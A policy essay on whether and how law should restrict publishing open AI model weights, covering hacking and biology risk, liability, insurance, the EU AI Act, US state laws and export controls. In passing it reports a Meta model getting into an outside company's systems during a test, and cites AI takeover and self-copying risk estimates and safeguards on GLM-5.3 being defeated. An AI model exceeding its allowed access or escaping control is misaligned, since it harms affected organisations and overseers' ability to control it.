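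In August 2025, the commentary could describe the advantage that the best models gave attackers as negligible. That is no longer a safe assumption for hacking, although harm from open models has been harder to establish than their abilities.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the question after a wave of serious software flaws became public in October. Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, had written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos had become public in April. Lambert expected more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger, and pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

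After the October flaws, Lambert largely kept this view but was nervous about it. Lambert no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a difficult and expensive change in how companies handle software, and also stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A month or two without a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about slower harm, and some of the calm may be due to repairs defenders made during their head start.

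### The case for holding some models back

People who favor withholding the most dangerous models think public weights give many attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious users can do, but acknowledged that it can also help defenders.

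A release threshold based only on capability is easy to understand but leaves out much of what matters. Commey notes that two equally capable models may call for different decisions if attackers can already get a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can make good use of only one.

The possible loss is largest in biology. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic. The essay puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and the added yearly chance of a similar pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1 percent. A 0.1 percent chance would give 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance of about one in 300 or a deadlier disease.

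The essay nevertheless concludes that such releases might do more good than harm, because safety researchers could use the weights to reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control. It puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, so even a small reduction would save many lives on average. It doesn't recommend publishing the weights, because deaths are likely and the benefit is uncertain. It tentatively opposes release once models can greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help experts develop new biological weapons.

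This conclusion depends on the benefit of open weights to safety research, which one reader questioned in a reply to the essay. The reader observed that safety researchers had made little use of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide much of the research benefit by publishing small models while keeping the largest private. According to the essay itself, the benefits of open weights would also be substantially lower if companies gave outside safety researchers better access.

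### The facts in dispute

Both sides can accept Commey's equations and still disagree about what numbers to put in them. Advocates of openness tend to expect that attackers will find substitutes quickly, that defenders will use open models well, and that most misuse will run into obstacles a model can't remove. Those who favour restriction expect more new attackers and think defenders need more time.

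The answer also differs between hacking and biology. A model that finds a software flaw can often help repair it, so defenders may gain a lot from having the same model as attackers. If a model helps someone make a virus, defenders still have to produce and distribute a vaccine. According to the essay on biological risks, much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the danger from amateurs, which would make public weights less risky. Such screening would not be enough once models can help with advanced weapons research.

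Developers could collect some of the missing figures now by recording how long their partners take to protect users after receiving a model, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work. Attackers who would act only if the weights were public are much harder to count, because many will never be identified. Yet their number largely determines the level of opportunistic misuse, which changed the results for controlled access more than the adversaries' speed did.

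## How should law treat releases that cannot be recalled?

If published weights could cause severe harm, the law should set conditions that developers must meet before publication, because no court order can retrieve the copies afterwards. Lawsuits are still a useful second source of pressure, especially when regulators know less than developers. Some governments now set such conditions, but many of their rules only require disclosure or rely on corrections that nobody can make once the weights are public.

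### Shavell's four tests

Lawmakers control dangerous activities mainly through liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, and safety regulation, which sets requirements that apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares the two by considering who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits most ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment also need safety regulation.

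In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel (2023) applied the four tests to a hosted chatbot and found that three tended to favour liability. Some of the results change for published weights.

| Test | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The provider, which has test results and records of use | The developer before publication; nobody has full records afterwards |
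| Can the injurer pay? | Usually for ordinary harm, but not for a catastrophe | The same limit applies, and whoever misused the model may have no money |
| May it escape a lawsuit? | Sometimes, though the provider's records can link the harm to the model | Often, because victims may not know which model was involved or who altered it |
| What does each system cost to run? | Lawsuits cost little while harm is rare | Lawsuits still cost little, but a successful one can't stop the copies |

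The knowledge test gives the best reason to be wary of safety rules. Sarel thinks AI developers probably know more than regulators about which precautions are possible and what they cost, because the technology changes so quickly. A regulator that knows less may demand useless tests or block a safe model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Union's model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before it gained its enforcement powers.

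But regulators sometimes know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to make a weapon, and a regulator that receives reports from several companies can see that they all plan to publish similar models. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, includes a similar case, in which each party knows its own circumstances but only the regulator knows about a danger common to all of them. Regulation can then correct for developers who underestimate the risk.

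Liability for $500 billion in harm deters a company worth $20 billion no more than liability for $20 billion would, because the company can't lose more than it owns. Irreversible harm makes this problem worse, since the company can't reduce what it owes by repairing the damage.

Shavell gives three reasons why victims may not sue: the harm affects many people slightly, it appears only after a long time, or nobody can tell who caused it. Published weights make the last two more likely, but they also preserve evidence. Sarel points out that a chatbot may have changed by the time a case reaches court, whereas an expert can still examine the exact file that a developer published years earlier. Finding out what an attacker did with the file is much harder.

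Under US negligence law, victims must also identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, notes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that not building or deploying a system does not count as one. This is a serious gap for open weights, because withholding them may be the only precaution that would have worked.

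Shavell (2012) showed that negligence law is cheaper to run than regulation because courts examine a party's behaviour only if harm occurs, while regulators have to check everyone. But when the harm is a rare and irreversible catastrophe, a court examines the behaviour too late to prevent the loss. Reviewing a model's weights before publication may be expensive, but a single review covers every copy that people later download.

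### Why reversibility is a useful dividing line

Shavell's second paper explains why neither system works perfectly. A party spends x on care and causes an accident with probability p(x). If an accident does harm h, the party has assets y, and victims sue with probability q, then under liability the party chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The last part means that the party counts only the smaller of the harm and its own assets, discounted for the chance that nobody sues. Society would want the party to minimise x + p(x)h.

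Suppose a developer that spends x million dollars on care has an accident with probability 10 percent divided by 1 + x. An accident with a hosted chatbot would do $250 million of harm, and one with a powerful set of published weights would do $12.25 billion. The sum of spending on care and expected harm is lowest when the developer spends $4 million on care for the chatbot and $34 million for the weights. But if the developer of the weights has $5 billion and victims have a 20 percent chance of suing it successfully, it expects to pay $1 billion after an accident and spends only $9 million on care.

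A regulator that couldn't tell the two releases apart would do best to require each developer to spend $24 million on care. That is $20 million too much for the chatbot and $10 million too little for the weights. But a regulator can easily see whether a developer is publishing weights, even if it understands little else about the model. If it required $4 million for the chatbot and $34 million for the weights, the combined cost of care and expected harm would fall from $98 million to $78 million.

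Liability adds nothing to the $24 million rule in this example, because liability alone would lead the developer of the weights to spend only $9 million. If victims could usually sue and developers could usually pay, the developers of the most dangerous models would spend more than the rule required. Shavell found that regulators should then set a lower minimum and rely on liability to make those developers spend more. Safety rules therefore matter most for harm that is too large or too hard to trace for the courts to handle.

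The example assumes that the weights are much more dangerous than the chatbot, which won't always be true. A small translation model does little harm when its weights are public, while a hosted model with strong hacking abilities can do a lot. Rules should therefore depend on both how dangerous a model is and whether anyone can withdraw it.

Some legal scholars would give lawsuits a larger role. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) disagrees with three authors who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil's main argument is that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks for other people. Liability also doesn't require anyone to write the correct safety standard in advance. This argument is good when courts can trace the harm and developers can pay for it, but larger harms require additional measures.

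### Making developers pay for uninsurable harm

Weil proposes strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove carelessness. US courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities. Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to cover, so Weil would add punitive damages to smaller cases that reveal the same danger. These are payments beyond the victim's loss, and they would make developers pay for part of the risk of a catastrophe before it happened.

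Suppose a type of failure causes 50 small incidents for every catastrophe, and the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage that nobody could pay for. Each small incident should then carry about $2 billion in punitive damages. If there were 500 small incidents for every catastrophe, the amount should be $200 million. Courts would have to choose between such figures with almost no data.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects to Weil's plan to base punitive damages on harm that never occurred. The damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, smaller harms that correlate with a catastrophe may be hard to find, courts' estimates would vary widely, and developers would learn little from the payments about what to fix. Trout adds that companies might prefer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil accepts that the plan would be a big change, since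 it has no precedent and current law generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour.

The plan also depends on small incidents happening first, and Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that it would not work for dangers without such warnings. In a discussion of the proposal, Weil also acknowledged that companies might learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the larger risk. Weil would therefore base damages largely on whether the precautions that prevent the small harm would also help prevent the large one.

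**Compulsory insurance.** Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A company could train or release a model only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. Shavell (2005) examines when such requirements improve care. Insurance works well if the insurer can observe a company's precautions and charge careful companies less. If it can't, the company has less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm.

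An insurer can inspect the provider of a hosted model every year and raise the premium or refuse to renew if the provider's monitoring gets worse. This threat is much weaker for published weights, because copies stay in use after the policy ends. The insurer would have to cover many years of possible harm at a premium it set before publication, which could make insurance very expensive or unavailable.

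Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends following the nuclear power model. Developers alone would be liable for AI catastrophes and serious near misses, whether or not they were at fault. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules. The cap makes insurance easier to sell, but developers would have no financial reason to prevent harm above it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that no commercial insurer can cover risks to human existence.

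A developer could instead post a bond, which is money it deposits before release and loses if the model causes harm. This ensures that some money is available, but it ties up capital. If a company could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere and the deposit earns 4 percent, a $1 billion bond costs it $60 million a year. The provider of a hosted model could get its money back after it switched the model off and the deadline for claims passed. A developer of published weights might have to leave the deposit in place for ten years, at a total cost of $600 million. A university or small company could not afford this, so requiring a large bond would in practice ban it from publishing weights.

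**Government cover.** Trout proposes that developers of large models pay the government a fee for each training run, in exchange for the government covering the damage from an otherwise uninsurable disaster. If experts estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $500 billion, the fee would be $50 million. The estimate would come from a survey of outside experts and the developers. The survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, which is meant to make honesty the best strategy when most other respondents are honest.

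Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests surveying mostly independent experts, ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and fining anyone who colludes. The fee should depend on the amount of computing used in training. This works less well for irreversible releases, because the same training run may produce a model that stays hosted or one that anyone can download. The survey could ask about each kind of release separately, and the fee could be higher for downloadable models. The government could not pay for a catastrophe that destroyed it, so in that case the fee would only be useful for giving developers a reason to be careful.

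### What current laws require before publication

None of the laws below requires a developer to obtain a permit before it publishes weights. They differ in how much they require beforehand.

| Law or programme | Before weights are public | After weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and security for the most capable models | Fines, limits on distribution, withdrawal or recall |
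| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, security plans and a report by the release date | Incident reports and fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety plan | Incident reports within 72 hours and fines |
| US review programme of 2026 | Voluntary review that apparently leaves out open weights | No known role for open weights |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to a European Commission Q&A, the rules cover providers outside the EU and models they give away.

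A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. Signatories agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and their safeguards must take account of how they plan to distribute it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the code puts more weight on pre-release precautions for open models because their misuse is hard to monitor afterwards.

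The code's timetable works less well for open weights than for hosted models. Signatories must write a risk report before release, but they need only give it to the Commission's AI Office by the day of release. The office can allow a further 15 working days if it receives a shorter report in the meantime. The office could then ask the provider of a hosted model to switch off a dangerous feature, but it would be too late to stop people from downloading open weights.

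The European Commission's strongest power over a model, under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, is to ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act provides for fines if the provider refuses. Withdrawal can stop further distribution. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return the system to its provider or stop its use. A provider can stop the use of a model it hosts, but once others have the weights, it can only ask them to delete their copies.

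These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. By the end of August, the Commission had sent its first requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

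In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) covered the first test of the new powers. In late November, the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These inquiries concern hosted or unreleased models, so they are limited evidence of how the Commission would treat a dangerous model with public weights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also reports criticism that the EU is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

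The Huxiu commentary identifies another gap. Most of the Act's duties begin when a provider first makes a model available in the EU, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. It is unclear, then, whether the duties covered the OpenAI research model behind most of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The gap also matters for theft, because a thief can take weights that the developer never intended to release.

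#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The law covers open weights because its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model. But a developer with weak precautions may still release a model's weights if it describes those precautions honestly.

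New York came closer to a direct limit. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December after agreeing on amendments that moved it toward California's focus on transparency.

State law reaches further back into development than the EU's rules. Huxiu notes that California counts the computing used in later retraining when deciding which models to cover, and that an Illinois law refers to development as well as deployment. The main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, but risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits let regulators see some of what happens earlier.

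#### The US federal review

In 2026, the Trump administration created a voluntary programme to review advanced models for safety. The government has published little about it, but MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently excludes open weights, partly because Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies campaigned against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from review.

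The exemption is backwards, because the government reviews hosted models, which their providers could still fix or withdraw, and apparently leaves out models with published weights, which nobody can take back. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which apparently would need no review.

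Reviewers could run a worst-case fine-tuning test on an open model, which doesn't rely on the model's safeguards. This answers a common defence of the exemption, that testing those safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, although the providers of closed models can respond when it happens.

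### What export controls can do

Export controls let a government require a licence before someone sends a product or technology abroad. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. The order worked because Anthropic still controlled every copy of both models.

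An order issued after publication would have come too late. US export rules generally do not cover public technology, and the government could not stop people in other countries from sharing files they already have. A January 2025 rule from the Biden administration would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it excluded published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.

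Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if the government applies them at the right points. Before publication, it could treat putting dangerous model weights online as an export that needs a licence. After publication, it can restrict the advanced chips and rented computing power that people need to run or retrain the largest models. MacCarthy would also ban model-sharing sites and cloud companies from offering models that fail a safety review.

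MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison works for people who would act only if a dangerous model were easy to find. It is weaker for determined attackers, because police can confiscate a gun but can't be sure they have found every copy of a file. A broad ban might also hinder defenders such as Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July break-in.

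Controls are also harder to maintain when similar models are available elsewhere. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) cites this, along with Anthropic's new safeguards, as a reason the government lifted the June order.

US developers might challenge a licensing rule in court as a restriction on free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include the protections given to speech. US courts have usually looked for clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt judicial review when a law requires a licence to publish. These safeguards would be sensible for model weights even if weights are not speech, because they make it harder for officials to block a release for political reasons or by never answering an application.

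### What has changed since 2024

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open model weights yet. It found too little evidence that open weights added enough risk to justify limits, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. This preserved the benefits of open models while keeping future policy choices open.

Monitoring can only protect against releases that haven't happened yet. For it to work as NTIA intended, it has to detect a dangerous ability in a model that is about to become public, and someone must have the power to respond.

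The evidence has changed since then. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 now have strong hacking abilities, and government institutes can test for these abilities before publication, as they did with Kimi K3. Proof of widespread harm is still limited, so the case for restrictions is stronger for hacking and biology than for open models in general.

The United States also has less influence over which models become public. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are now Chinese, and wants the US government to make safer American alternatives a national priority. These alternatives could attract ordinary users and businesses, but probably not people who want a dangerous capability.

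### Rules that depend on whether a release is reversible

Governments could add four kinds of rules for dangerous models that developers plan to publish. Each would hinder open research and competition, and would work less well if foreign developers published similar models.

| Rule | Cost to open research | Effect of foreign releases | Advantage for large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower danger threshold for publishing weights | Researchers lose the strongest open models | A similar foreign release removes much of the benefit | Companies that sell hosted access face fewer free competitors |
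| A required hosted stage | A delay of weeks or months | Rivals may publish during the delay | Smaller developers have to pay for hosting |
| Outside testing before publication | Delay and possibly fees | Testers may get no early access to foreign models | Fees take a larger share of a small budget |
| Security against theft | Little, because the duty can end at publication | Thieves may turn to less protected foreign developers | Large companies can spread the cost over more customers |

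A government could set a lower capability threshold for banning the publication of a model's weights than for banning hosted access. For example, it could allow a model with strong hacking abilities as a hosted service but forbid publication of its weights. This directly prevents an irreversible release, but it does the most damage to open research. Giving approved researchers secure access could reduce that damage, though approval tends to favour people at well-known institutions.

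The threshold should also take account of what is already public. The EU code similarly exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. But if each foreign release automatically raises the threshold, the least careful developer in the world sets the standard for everyone. Regulators should therefore check that the published model provides the same dangerous ability, and keep a separate limit on the total risk.

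A law could require developers to host a dangerous model for a fixed period before publishing it. Moonshot and Z.AI both chose to host a model briefly before publishing it, so a short wait is commercially possible. Two months would give testers and defenders more time. It would inconvenience researchers moderately, but they could use the hosted version in the meantime.

The wait is only useful if someone can act on what they learn during it. A regulator would need the power to extend the wait, and would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. If a small developer can't run a hosting service, the law could allow another company to host its model.

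Özcan and colleagues observe that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Independent testing before publication would reduce these differences between companies, if the testers also try retraining the model to cause harm. A $5 million test would cost 0.1 percent of a $5 billion development budget but a quarter of a $20 million one. Governments should therefore pay for small developers' tests or exempt models that are clearly harmless.

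The hardest choice is what should happen if the testers miss their deadline. If the developer can publish anyway, an understaffed agency will let dangerous weights through. But requiring the developer to wait would let the agency block a release by doing nothing, which would benefit companies with hosted models. One solution is to allow publication after the deadline unless early screening has found a serious danger, in which case the agency would have to ask a court for more time.

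Security duties, which require developers to guard against model theft, have the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. They protect weights that a developer has decided not to publish, and they barely affect open research. Liability gives too little protection because a state agency that steals a model is unlikely to pay damages, and the developer may be unable to. California and the EU already include security in their rules, but the duty should begin during training, before a model is ready for release. Small companies would need help with the cost, for example through shared secure data centres.

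Foreign releases weaken the first three rules most. The EU can fine a foreign provider, but collecting the fine is difficult if the company has no assets or customers in the EU. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments. MacCarthy wants the United States to require safety reviews for access to its market, which could also give it more influence in talks with China.

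China's government might have its own reasons to agree to limits. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July for more openness in AI but also for security and control, and argues that China has not yet decided how to balance them. An agreement limited to weights that could help people make biological weapons or attack essential services would be easier to reach than one covering all open models. Without an agreement, a national threshold can delay public access to dangerous weights only until a developer elsewhere publishes similar ones.
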